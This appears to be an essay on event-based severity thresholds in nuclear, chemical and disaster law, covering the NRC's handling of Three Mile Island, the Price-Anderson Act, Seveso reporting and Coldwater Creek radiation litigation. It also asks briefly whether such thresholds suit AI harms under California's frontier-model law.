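# Event-based severity thresholds in disaster, nuclear and industrial accident law, and whether they fit AI harms

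## What an event-based threshold is and how one is built

An event-based threshold is a rule that attaches a legal consequence to a single event only if the event reaches a stated size, such as a number of deaths or a sum of damage. Legislators have used such thresholds for decades in laws on nuclear accidents, chemical plants and disaster relief, and more recently in laws on artificial intelligence. Insurers also write them into contracts. A threshold may determine whether injured people get help with a lawsuit, which accidents must be reported to a government, when relief money is paid, or what a company has to prepare for.

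Whether deaths meet an event-based threshold can depend on whether they count as one event. Suppose a law imposes a duty whenever more than 50 people die in one event. In one hypothetical case, a tank at a chemical plant explodes and kills 60 people in a day. In another, a leaking pipe kills one person a month for five years, which also adds up to 60 deaths. The explosion meets the threshold at once, but the leak meets it only if somebody has the power to treat five years of leaking as one event. Otherwise, the leak counts as 60 events with one death each and never meets the threshold, however long it continues.

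The invented rule closely resembles a limit proposed by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limit covers accidents at major industrial sites that kill 50 people or more "in a single event". HSE would treat the risk as intolerable if the chance of such an accident were greater than one in 5,000 a year. A plant exactly at the limit, with 50 deaths each time, would kill an average of one person a century in such accidents. The criterion does not apply to the leak, which kills twelve people a year, because no single event kills 50.

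### The five components

Whoever drafts an event-based threshold has to decide what counts as an event, what to measure, which losses to add together, who determines whether the threshold has been met, and what happens if it has.

Definitions of the event tend to be short and to leave room for argument. In American nuclear law, an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" is an event that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds to have caused both a substantial release and substantial damage outside the site. Under *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the event may consist of "one or more related happenings", so two valve failures an hour apart can be one event if the NRC considers them related. *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the European Union's law on chemical accidents, known as the Seveso Directive, defines a major accident as an occurrence such as a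 major emission, fire or explosion that results from "uncontrolled developments" and leads to serious danger. On a natural reading, a plant that vents a little gas every day, as designed, has not had a major accident.

Deaths and money are the obvious measures of severity, but regulators also use radiation dose, tonnes of chemical, hectares of damaged habitat and kilometres of river. *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, an annex to the Seveso Directive, uses a more unusual unit. It multiplies the number of people affected by the number of hours, so an accident can meet the threshold even if no one suffered much. An evacuation of more than two hours counts once the product reaches 500, which could mean 100 people out of their homes for five hours or 20 people for 25 hours. For a loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone, the threshold is 1,000.

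The third component is the aggregation rule, written or implied, that determines which losses count as part of one event. American spill reporting has an unusually clear one. A facility must notify the authorities when it releases a set amount of a hazardous substance, the "reportable quantity", in any 24-hour period, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *EPCRA Release Notification of RQ in Any 24-Hour Period*. EPA's *Multiple Releases During 24-Hour Period* explains that separate spills of the same substance within that period count together. If the reportable quantity is 100 pounds, a plant that spills 60 pounds in the morning and 60 in the evening must report a release of 120 pounds. It doesn't have to report the same two spills if they happen three days apart. A steady leak of four pounds an hour also never reaches the threshold, although it releases 96 pounds a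 day and about 35,000 pounds a year.

The same reporting system has a separate rule for steady releases. EPA's *CERCLA and EPCRA Continuous Release Reporting* describes a reduced reporting option for releases that are "continuous" and "stable in quantity and rate", such as radon from a stockpile. The facility makes an initial call and files a written report, with a follow-up at the first anniversary, and a significant increase counts as a new release. Regulators can therefore write a rule for something slow, but this one only reduces the paperwork for releases that are already large enough to report, so it doesn't cover the four-pound seep.

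Lee Anne Fennell, a law professor at the University of Chicago, compares this kind of legal decision to turning a grey photograph into black and white, where every point must become one or the other. In *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018), she argues that the choice of what to group together is decisive. Her subject is tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but she thinks much of law works the same way. Courts are reluctant to combine claims. Porat and Posner, in *Aggregation and law* (2012), describe a plaintiff with two independent claims, each with a 0.4 probability of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.64, yet the plaintiff will usually lose. A plaintiff will also usually lose with two complaints of misconduct that are each too slight for a remedy, even if they would be serious enough together. If judges take the same approach to a statute with no written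 aggregation rule, they will treat the leak's sixty deaths separately instead of adding them together.

Who decides whether a threshold has been met varies. The operator of a leaking plant must determine for itself whether the leak has passed the reportable quantity. The NRC decides whether a nuclear accident was extraordinary. The President decides whether an event is a major disaster, the category that opens the largest federal relief programmes in the United States, after a recommendation from the disaster agency FEMA. A plant operator who measures a release and checks it against a table has little discretion, while the President has a great deal, so two rules with the same number can produce very different results in cases close to the threshold.

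### Four consequences, and why their numbers differ

The fifth component, what follows, takes four main forms in the laws that matter here.

A threshold can make compensation easier to claim. Once the NRC finds that an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has taken place, the plant's operator and its insurers lose certain defences they could otherwise raise in court. An injured person can sue without this finding, but the defendant then keeps every defence. Even with the finding, the injured person must still sue, and the defendant may still dispute the injury, its cause and its cost.

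An event-based threshold can also create a duty to report. EU member states must notify the European Commission of a major accident if it kills one person, sends six people inside the plant to hospital for at least a day, or does €2 million of damage on the site or €500,000 outside it. An annex to the EU rules lists several other tests, and meeting any one is enough.

A threshold can also be set in public money. *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, includes a per capita indicator: the dollars of damage per resident that suggest a state needs federal aid. FEMA set the indicator at $1 in 1999 and adjusts it each year for inflation, with a minimum of $1 million per disaster. At the original figure, a state of six million people would have needed about $6 million of damage to public property and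 services. The indicator is more a guide than a requirement, since FEMA may recommend aid for heavy local damage even when the statewide total falls short. FEMA also considers the state's other disasters in the previous twelve months, which partly relaxes the rule of assessing one event at a time.

Finally, a threshold can determine what a regulated firm must plan for, even before anything has gone wrong. Under the Seveso Directive, planning duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance is on the site. For bromine, *Named dangerous substances* (2020) gives 20 tonnes for the lower tier of duties and 100 for the upper. Operators in both tiers must write a policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also produce a safety report that identifies how a major accident might happen and shows that they have taken the necessary measures. The tonnage determines which operators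 must plan, but what they must plan for depends on how the law defines a major accident. If the definition covers only sudden accidents, that law gives firms no reason to look for slower ones.

Because these consequences differ so much, a number that suits one may be wrong for another. A single death is enough to require a report to Brussels, which is a small burden. The NRC's casualty test is met when five people are dead or in hospital, and HSE's limit starts at 50 deaths. One directive sets two numbers for bromine. An operator with 100 tonnes on site must write a safety report, but an accidental discharge of five tonnes, 5 per cent of that quantity, is enough to require notification.

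The NRC's everyday safety limits include a large margin, so a release above one of them is a possible cause for concern but would not be expected to do substantial damage. The NRC therefore chose separate values for extraordinary occurrences, and it stresses that those values do not mark the dose at which radiation begins to harm people. HSE's criterion of 50 deaths goes back to a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A legislator who borrows a threshold from another statute would do well to find out first what purpose it served there.

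### Slow-onset, latent and diffuse harm

The leak is only one example of how serious harm can fail to meet an event-based threshold. It helps to distinguish three easily confused properties, because each causes problems for a different part of the rule.

Slow-onset harm, such as drought, builds up over weeks, years or decades with no single moment of impact. The UN's disaster office (UNDRR), in its *Definition* of a disaster, contrasts drought and sea-level rise, which emerge gradually, with sudden disasters such as a flash flood or a chemical explosion. The first component of a threshold, the event, is hard to identify in slow-onset harm because nobody can name the day on which a drought happened.

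Latent harm appears long after its cause. A roofer who cut asbestos boards in his twenties may fall ill in his fifties, since the symptoms of mesothelioma, a cancer caused almost exclusively by asbestos, can take up to 30 years to appear, according to HSE's *Asbestos*. *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts deaths from all asbestos-related diseases at around 5,000 a year. When an event-based threshold misses such harm, the reason is usually a time limit on what it counts. The NRC counts only people who die or enter hospital within 30 days of the event. But the Seveso definition covers danger that is "immediate or delayed", so a threshold can include latent harm and still require an event.

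Diffuse harm is spread over many victims, whose losses are each small or separate but large in total. A bank that overcharges two million customers by $3 each has taken $6 million, and few of them will complain. The difficulty for a threshold is how to add up such losses. One of the NRC's tests for substantial damage requires at least 50 people to lose $5,000 or more each, with a total of at least $1 million. Another requires a total of $5 million, however it is spread. A nuclear accident that costs 200 households $5,000 each therefore qualifies, with $1 million in damage, while one that costs 4,000 households $1,000 each does not, even though the damage is $4 million.

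HSE's limits on individual risk have the same problem. For a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them, the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. In a town of 10,000 people, the invented leak, with its twelve deaths a year, gives each resident a risk of about one in 830, far over the limit. If the same twelve deaths were spread over a city of a million, each resident's risk would be about one in 83,000, which is within the limit. HSE would still expect the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept.

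Harm can be slow, latent or diffuse without being all three. The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 was sudden, but much of its harm was latent. New York's fire department lost 343 members that day. Toxic dust from the collapse made others ill, and NewsNation's *FDNY deaths from 9/11 illnesses now equal to number who died* reported that deaths from illness had also reached 343. By September 2026, a press release in the American Press put them at more than 400. A count that closed after 30 days would have missed those later deaths. A drought is slow but need not be latent, since farmers can see their crops failing. A power cut that spoils the food in a million refrigerators causes diffuse harm that is neither slow nor latent. The harm from asbestos across a country over a century is slow, latent and diffuse.

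California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, uses an event-based threshold to define what developers must plan for. It counts only harm from a "single incident", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Some harm from AI could happen suddenly, for instance if a cyberattack wrecked a power grid overnight. How much will instead build up gradually, and how did the older laws treat gradual harm?

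## The extraordinary nuclear occurrence and the Three Mile Island decision

The American rule on extraordinary nuclear occurrences was tested by the accident at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a reactor there lost its cooling and part of its core melted. All the plant's releases of radioactive material took six weeks to return to normal limits. Residents asked the NRC to find that the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, which would have made it easier for them to sue. The NRC decided in 1980 that it was not, and in 2000 it declined to change the criteria it had used.

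### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make money available to the public after a catastrophic accident and to get private companies to build reactors despite the threat of enormous claims, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft of the NRC's report to Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). Reactors were hard to insure because there were few of them to share the risk and a single loss could be huge. Insurers therefore formed pools to divide the risk among many companies, which together could offer $60 million of cover. The federal government promised another $500 million, and Congress capped total liability for one nuclear incident at the combined $560 million. Under the act, a "nuclear incident" is any occurrence that causes injury or damage through the hazardous properties of nuclear material, whether or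 not the NRC finds it extraordinary.

Since 1975 the owners of large reactors have gradually taken over the government's share. Each owner buys a first layer of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a fixed maximum per reactor for each incident. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the two layers exceeded $560 million, and the federal promise effectively ended for large reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues reported that the layers came to $13.4 billion in October 2020, with 94 reactors in operation. The first layer rose from $450 million to $500 million in 2024, and the total is now about $16 billion. Congress renewed the act that year, through 2065. It has also committed to consider further compensation if an accident costs more than the cap, but has not set an amount. Some writers on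 AI liability have proposed the act as a model for AI companies.

### What the finding changes for a claimant

A fund doesn't help people who cannot win their cases, and under ordinary state law, someone harmed by a nuclear accident might have to prove that the operator was negligent. That is difficult for an outsider to the plant. In 1966 Congress added the extraordinary nuclear occurrence to the act to remove this obstacle for victims of the worst accidents. The NRC writes waivers of certain defences into its agreements with operators and into their insurance policies, but the waivers take effect only if the NRC later finds that an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has happened.

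The NRC's *In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island* (1980), its decision on the 1979 accident, lists the effects of declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Claimants no longer have to prove negligence, defendants can't argue that a claimant contributed to the injury, and claimants have longer to sue. The extra time matters most for latent harm, since a cancer may appear after an ordinary deadline has passed. Claimants must still prove their injury, its cause and its cost. Someone with cancer is likely to find the cause hardest to prove, because a tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other.

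Congress limited the waivers to exceptional accidents because it thought ordinary tort law could deal with the rest. The operator or anyone affected may petition for a finding, and the NRC may also act on its own initiative. If the NRC doesn't expect to have enough information for a finding within seven days of learning of an event, it must publish a call for evidence. It then has 90 days to make a finding, which it may extend. If it makes no finding in that time, the Code of Federal Regulations treats the event as not extraordinary. Congress barred the courts from reviewing the NRC's decision so that disputes about the finding wouldn't delay compensation.

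### The release test and the damage test

The statute requires findings of a substantial release and substantial damage outside the site, and in 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set numerical thresholds for both.

The release test concerns either the dose to people or the contamination of land. For people, the limits are 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid and most other organs, and 60 rem to the skin. An average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, so the whole-body limit equals more than 60 years of natural radiation. The NRC adds radiation from outside the body to that from radioactive material people breathe, drink or eat. It doesn't have to identify anyone who received such a dose, because the test covers people who "were, could have been, or might be exposed".

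For land, at least 100 square metres outside the site must be contaminated above a set level. On land the operator doesn't own or lease, the limit for beta or gamma radiation is 4 millirads an hour, measured one centimetre from the surface at least eight hours after the material settles. The limit for alpha radiation is 0.35 microcuries per square metre from elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium, and 3.5 from other elements. These limits are ten times higher on adjoining land that the operator owns or leases.

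If an event passes the release test, the NRC turns to the damage test. Any one of the findings below is enough to meet it. The approximate figures in the last column are adjusted for US consumer prices, which are roughly nine and a half times as high as in 1968.

| Finding | Figure set in 1968 | Equivalent in 2026 money |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or hospital admissions within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury | 5 people | – |
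| Damage to any one person | $2.5 million | $24 million |
| Total damage | $5 million | $48 million |
| Damage to each of at least 50 people | $5,000 each and $1 million in total | $48,000 each and $9.5 million in total |

The NRC still uses the 1968 dollar figures. Unlike FEMA's per capita indicator, they don't rise with inflation, so they have fallen by about nine-tenths in real terms. This makes the damage test easier to meet every year, but it doesn't help claimants if the release was too small to reach the dose limits, which inflation doesn't affect.

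The dollar figures count only the cost of putting property back into use, the loss of its use, its value if restoration isn't practical, and financial losses from protective actions such as evacuation. They exclude medical bills and lost earnings from illness. A person who develops leukaemia ten years after an accident would add nothing to the damage total and would also fall outside the 30-day count, so late cancers alone could not lead to a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, however many there were. But a release large enough to expose people to 20 rem would probably force an evacuation, and the cost of that could meet the damage test without any injuries. The leukaemia patient could then benefit from the finding.

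The drafters expected the release test to be easier to meet than the damage test. They set the release limits so low that they thought an accident was extremely unlikely to meet the damage test without also exceeding those limits. The regulations still include this explanation, although Three Mile Island gave the NRC reason to doubt it.

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under President Trump's May 2025 executive order. Two of its proposals would amend the part of the regulations that contains these tests, but neither would change the numbers. The microreactor proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would extend the provisions on extraordinary occurrences to operators with a new type of licence. The NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing* would require liability insurance for plants that reprocess spent fuel. The NRC plans to publish the final rules in January and February 2027, according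 to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### How the NRC judged Three Mile Island

The accident was extraordinary in the ordinary sense of the word, as the NRC said at the start of its decision. It badly damaged the reactor, led the Governor of Pennsylvania to advise some people within five miles to leave, and caused anxiety throughout the country. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. But the damage test covers only damage outside the site, so it excludes the cost of repairing or cleaning up the plant.

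In August 1979 the NRC appointed a panel of its own staff to compare the accident with the two tests. The panel held a hearing in Harrisburg, where seven people spoke, and reported at the end of December. It had to decide how long the accident had lasted and where "offsite" began. It counted all releases from 28 March to 9 May, when every discharge from the reactor was back within the NRC's everyday limits. It treated everything beyond the plant's permanent fence as offsite, including some land that belonged to the operator.

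The hardest question was who "could have been" exposed. The panel calculated doses for three hypothetical people. The first stood wherever the instruments had recorded the highest doses, although the panel knew of nobody who had been there. The second stayed outdoors just beyond the plant's boundary, at the spots with the highest exposure, for as long as the releases lasted. The third always knew where the radiation was strongest and could be there throughout the accident. The panel also increased the recorded doses to allow for measurement error, but did not reduce them to correct for the dosimeters' known tendency to read too high, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

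Even with these assumptions, the doses were well below the limits. The panel's upper-bound estimates, based on how much material had escaped, were about 4 to 25 times below them. A separate calculation from radiation measurements put the highest whole-body dose at about 1.4 rem, 14 times below its limit, and the highest skin dose at about 9 rem, 6.6 times below its limit. Ground contamination was also below the limits, by a factor of about six in the closest case. The largest dose to any real person was probably about 75 millirem (0.075 rem), which is roughly three months of natural radiation and less than 1/250 of the whole-body limit.

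Lawyers for residents who had brought class actions argued that the panel had left out a more vulnerable person. They imagined a child at the site boundary who kept moving to stay downwind of the plant throughout the 43 days that it released radioactive iodine. The thyroid absorbs iodine, and they calculated that the child's thyroid dose could have reached the limit. The NRC rejected the example as unrealistic and agreed with the panel that no infant could plausibly have been near the boundary.

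The NRC had accepted a calculation for one person who could not have existed and refused to consider a calculation for another. I think the difference in what the two calculations can prove explains this better than bias does.

If a hypothetical person who was always in the worst place would have stayed below the limit, then everyone else did too, but a hypothetical child exceeding the limit doesn't show that any real person did.

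The test's wording does leave room for the lawyers' reading, since "could have been" has no obvious stopping point. The NRC dealt with this by treating the limits as a guide to what "substantial" means. It would consider the test met if realistic calculations gave doses in the "tens of rems", but not if only extreme ones did. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky criticised the limits themselves as reflecting an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

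The NRC made no finding on damage. The lawsuits in Harrisburg sought compensation for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, which were hard to value before the courts had ruled. The NRC also doubted that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release. Because the accident had not met the release test, the NRC didn't have to settle the question of damage.

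The NRC explained why the damage test had been difficult to apply. It observed that the history of the law seemed to concern "rather sudden offsite releases" that expose people and contaminate property, not a long accident that causes anxiety and some evacuation but little radiation. After a sudden release, officials can estimate the immediate losses, and the waivers can speed up payment. At Three Mile Island, most people with evacuation costs had already received compensation, and the other losses would take years of litigation to establish.

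The eventual payments suggest that the accident would have passed the damage test. By 2000 they exceeded $70 million, mostly for evacuation, according to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That figure includes the cost of handling claims. Arceneaux and colleagues divide a total of about $71 million into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses. Even $42 million is more than eight times the $5 million threshold. Some of it may have covered losses that aren't on the NRC's list, but the margin is wide. It remains uncertain whether evacuation costs legally count when the release itself was small, a question the NRC left open.

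The refusal probably hurt the residents less than these sums suggest. Most evacuees received their money without the finding. With it, people who blamed an illness on the accident would have had more time to sue and would not have had to prove negligence, but they would still have had to show that a very low dose had made them ill.

### The petition to change the criteria

On 20 July 1979, the NRC announced that it would consider whether the Three Mile Island accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Four days later, two campaign groups, the Public Citizen Litigation Group and the Critical Mass Energy Project, petitioned it on behalf of five people who had lived in Middletown at the time of the accident. The groups asked the NRC to find that the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and, whatever it decided, to change its criteria. The 1980 decision settled the first request,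 but the second remained open for another 20 years.

The petitioners pointed to the evacuation, the harm to local businesses, the large early payments, the lawsuits and the radiation released. They also argued that the congressional committee behind the 1966 law had wanted only to separate serious accidents from events in which "nothing untoward or unusual" had happened. On this reading, an accident much less serious than Three Mile Island could qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and the NRC had the discretion to set its numerical thresholds accordingly.

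The NRC was at first partly persuaded. In 1980 it said the accident showed a need to re-examine the criteria, and in April 1985 it proposed three alternatives, citing several problems with the existing ones. As Travers (2000) recalled in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, medical tests for radiation injury were inconclusive, partly because the symptoms can resemble those of stress. Financial losses were hard to estimate quickly, and the dose limits were higher than those in the EPA's emergency guides, which officials use to decide when to take measures such as evacuation. The NRC also noted that when Congress created the waivers, people expected a nuclear catastrophe to involve a large release over a short period, but Three Mile Island suggested that a slower accident might also be serious enough to qualify.

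Option 1 lowered the whole-body limit from 20 rem to 5, and required that people had received such doses or probably would. For damage, it replaced clinical evidence of injury with a dose of 100 rads, which is in the range that causes radiation sickness, to at least five people. For the radiation that matters most here, a rad is about the same as a rem. Option 1 also replaced the value of property damage with counts officials could make soon after an accident, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work.

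Option 2 used the same lower dose limits but applied them to anyone who could have been near the site boundary throughout the accident. Its most original feature was a test of collective dose, the sum of the doses to everyone within 50 miles. The threshold was 100,000 person-rem, such as one rem each for 100,000 people or a tenth of a rem each for a million. This would have let the damage test count harm that was spread across many people or slow to appear. On a common modern estimate of about five fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, a dose at the threshold would eventually cause about 50 deaths. Few if any would occur within 30 days, and doctors could not tell which cancer deaths the accident had caused.

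Option 3 removed the separate damage test. The NRC would make the finding if, for example, the dose in the air outside the site exceeded 10 rads over 24 hours, or contamination made property unfit for normal use. This was simpler, but the 24-hour limit would have excluded some slow releases. A dose of one rad a day for a month totals 30 rads but never exceeds 10 in a day, so the release would qualify only if it also left enough contamination.

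Twenty-seven letters arrived in response, and no option had wide support. Illinois's nuclear safety department called the existing two-part process complicated and subjective, and Mississippi's health department favoured Option 3. Eight commenters, many of them speaking for electricity companies, wanted no change. They thought the NRC had struggled to apply the criteria because the accident wasn't serious enough to meet them. One quoted the same words about "nothing untoward or unusual" as the petitioners, but to argue that Congress had wanted a threshold. The phrase partly supports both sides, because it rules out waivers for routine events but doesn't specify how far above routine an accident must be.

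In October 2000 the NRC withdrew all three options and denied the petition. It objected that a limit of 5 rem would allow a finding after releases unlikely to cause detectable injury. It also rejected the comparison with the EPA's guides, since a dose that justifies an evacuation does not necessarily justify taking away a company's legal defences. Option 3 conflicted with the statute, which requires findings on both release and damage. The NRC also now believed that experts could estimate financial losses promptly enough, and that in any case Congress had known the criteria would be hard to apply.

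The NRC was also less worried about the medical evidence, because it expected an accident to reach the $5 million threshold before five people were dead or in hospital. It cited the $70 million paid after Three Mile Island. But most of that money went on evacuation, so the example supports the NRC's point only if evacuation costs count as damage, a question it had declined to decide in 1980. In the denial, the NRC also did not answer its own concern about slow accidents. It listed the concern among its reasons for the 1985 proposal, then discussed only the other three.

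Lower dose limits probably wouldn't have helped the people of Middletown. The highest whole-body dose the panel estimated from measurements, about 1.4 rem, is well below both 5 and 20 rem. The greater obstacle was the statute's requirement of a substantial release, which the NRC had no power to remove. The petitioners had a stronger case for future accidents, in which doses might fall between the old and new limits, or a large population might receive a small dose.

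Travers acknowledged that the answer took 21 years because the NRC had given the request a low priority. Public Citizen, on the petitioners' side, announced the result under the headline *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

### Where one nuclear event ends and another begins

The residents' lawyers had also asked the NRC in 1980 to postpone its decision until there was no longer a risk that the damaged reactor would release more radiation during the cleanup. The NRC strongly disagreed because the reactor had reached cold shutdown and its releases had fallen to the normal operating range, so any later release above the limits would be a separate incident. The NRC also didn't want to wait because cleanup might take several more years, while Congress had wanted a prompt decision and the court in Harrisburg needed to know which rules to apply.

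This is an aggregation rule, although the regulations don't use those words. The NRC combined six weeks of releases because they all came from the accident of 28 March, but it wouldn't add releases from the cleanup, even though the accident made the cleanup necessary. Suppose a neighbour had received 12 rem in April 1979 and another 12 rem from a cleanup release two years later. The total of 24 rem is over the whole-body limit of 20, but neither dose reaches it alone. A plant whose releases always stay within the normal range never starts an event, and people who sued over decades of radioactive releases have had to do so without the help of a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

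Dividing an accident into several incidents can make the threshold harder to reach, but it increases the money available to victims. The liability cap applies to each nuclear incident, so two incidents make twice as much available as one. People harmed by a series of small releases would want the NRC to treat the releases as one event, so that together they might reach the threshold. If an accident costs more than the cap, its victims would do better if it counted as several incidents.

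Japan's nuclear regulator had to make a similar choice about several reactors at one site. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, it rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi separately on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Each received a provisional 5. On 12 April the regulator combined the three as a single event and rated it 7, based on a new estimate of the total release to the air. The estimate was 370,000 terabecquerels, expressed as an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine. Combining the reactors probably made little difference to the rating, because level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels and a third of the total would have been enough.

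The international scale is used to communicate how serious an accident is and doesn't determine compensation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, however, counting an accident as three incidents instead of one could add billions of dollars to the compensation available. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. That is about 15 times the $13.4 billion available for one American incident in 2020, and about five times what three separate incidents would have provided.

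## Radiation harm without an accident: Coldwater Creek, Rocky Flats and the compensation act

People who fall ill after years beside radioactive waste can sue under the Price-Anderson Act, even without a specific accident date like that of Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979. They need only a nuclear incident, which under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* can be "any occurrence" in which nuclear material causes illness, injury, death, damage to property or loss of its use. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, no minimum financial loss and no limit on how long the occurrence may last.

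Congress did not define "occurrence," and Guttman (2002), in *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, described how judges had interpreted it. One relied on a dictionary definition to conclude that contamination from thorium waste at a plant in West Chicago was an occurrence. Others applied the act to workers' continuing exposure on the job, and one applied it to radioactive tritium leaking from Swatch watches. The judges who read the word narrowly did so for reasons other than how slowly the harm developed. In a case about a chemical plant that ran from 1918 to 1956, the court held that an occurrence could happen only at a site with a government indemnity agreement. Another court excluded radiation experiments on cancer patients because nobody had released the radiation by accident.

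Slow contamination can therefore be a nuclear incident. Since 1988 claimants have been able to bring such cases in a federal court, which applies mostly state law, usually including the state's deadline for suing. Guttman mentions a court that dismissed a claim because the state's deadline made no allowance for latent illness, although the court recognised the result was unjust.

### The "same origin" rule in the nuclear conventions

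The two main treaties on nuclear liability have a written aggregation rule. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. The United Nations text of the Vienna Convention has the same wording.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the Paris text, confirms that an incident need not be an accident. An uncontrolled release that lasts for some time is one incident if it comes from "one single phenomenon", even if it stops and restarts. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, interprets the Vienna Convention the same way. Under this rule, the imagined neighbour of Three Mile Island who received 12 rem twice, two years apart, could argue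 that both doses came from one incident. The argument might still fail, because the Paris commentary also says that the occurrences in a series should fall "within a certain period of time", but gives no length.

Claimants under the Paris Convention must prove cause but not negligence. They have 30 years from the incident to sue over an injury, so a child who drank contaminated water in 1960 would have lost the right to sue in 1990, possibly before any cancer appeared. The convention also excludes factories that process natural uranium, because it is only weakly radioactive and cannot start a chain reaction. That exclusion would probably have kept Coldwater Creek, the best-known American case of slow contamination, outside the convention.

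### Two sisters and the standard of care

During and after the Second World War, Mallinckrodt Chemical Works processed uranium in downtown St. Louis, Missouri, for the American atomic bomb programme. From 1946 its waste went to a site near the airport and Coldwater Creek, and some later went to a second site near the creek, about a mile downstream. Some of the waste sat in drums and some lay uncovered on the ground, and contaminants leached into the creek (Leung, Tang and colleagues, *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, 2025). The US government officially acknowledged the contamination only in the late 1980s. The Army Corps of Engineers has been cleaning up the area since the 1990s (Nuclear News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination*, 2026).

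The sisters Nikki Mazzocchio and Angela Kraus lived and worked in Hazelwood, a suburb beside the creek, in the 1980s and 1990s, and both developed cancer. In 2022 they sued companies that had handled the waste, along with the airport authority that now owns the first site. One of the companies, Cotter Corporation, had taken over the waste at the downstream site. The sisters allege that Cotter dried much of it and shipped it out by rail, mixed the rest into soil that went to a landfill, and certified the site as clean when it was not.

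Neither side denied that decades of seepage could be a nuclear incident. They disagreed about the standard of care, meaning how careful the companies had to be. The companies argued that only federal radiation limits could set that standard, so the sisters had to show that someone had broken those limits. Five federal appeals courts, the Third, Sixth, Seventh, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, had taken that view in cases between 1991 and 2008. The first case arose from Three Mile Island.

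For slow exposure, the federal standard works much like an event-based threshold, except that it applies to the dose in a year rather than in an event. The NRC's general limit for members of the public is now 0.1 rem a year. A neighbour who received 0.09 rem every year for 30 years would have a total dose of 2.7 rem but no claim, because no single year exceeded the limit. Someone who received 0.11 rem in one year and nothing afterwards could sue.

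In October 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected the companies' argument in *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation* (2024). The act requires courts to apply state law unless it conflicts with one section, which contains no radiation limits. The court also relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about a worker contaminated with plutonium. In that case the justices accepted that federal agencies would regulate nuclear safety while juries awarded damages under state law, despite the tension between the two. The NRC had said in 1986 that obeying its rules did not guarantee protection from lawsuits.

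The other circuits feared that juries without scientific training would set their own radiation limits, which might differ from one trial to the next. Operators could then owe damages for releases that the NRC had allowed. This worry is reasonable, but it is an argument for changing the statute, and the Eighth Circuit's reading fits the existing text better.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal on 18 May 2026 and gave no reasons. The federal government thought the Eighth Circuit was wrong but had advised the Court to wait. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026) explains that the government first wanted to see whether the choice of standard would change the result of the case. It may well do so, since both Cotter and the trial court had indicated that Cotter would win under the federal limits, according to *Mazzocchio v. Cotter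 Corp., Brooding Federal Interests, and Problems of Preemption*, a Columbia Law Review comment that supports the Eighth Circuit's ruling. The sisters can now continue their case under Missouri law, but no court has yet decided whether the waste made them ill.

### What the cancer study can prove

The best evidence on that question comes from a follow-up study of people whose baby teeth were collected in St. Louis. From 1958, families there donated their children's teeth to a survey of fallout from nuclear tests. The survey recorded home addresses before anyone had reason to connect the creek with cancer. Between 2021 and 2024, Leung and colleagues recruited 5,361 of the roughly 55,000 donors born between 1945 and 1966 and asked about their health. They analysed 4,209 people, whose average age was 63, and compared those who had grown up near the creek with those who had lived more than 20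 kilometres away.

| Distance of childhood home from the creek | Participants | Share reporting cancer | Estimated extra cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 139 | 30.0% | 700 |
| 1 to 5 km | 609 | 28.1% | 450 |
| 5 to 20 km | 2,086 | 25.3% | 90 |
| More than 20 km | 1,375 | 23.9% | – |

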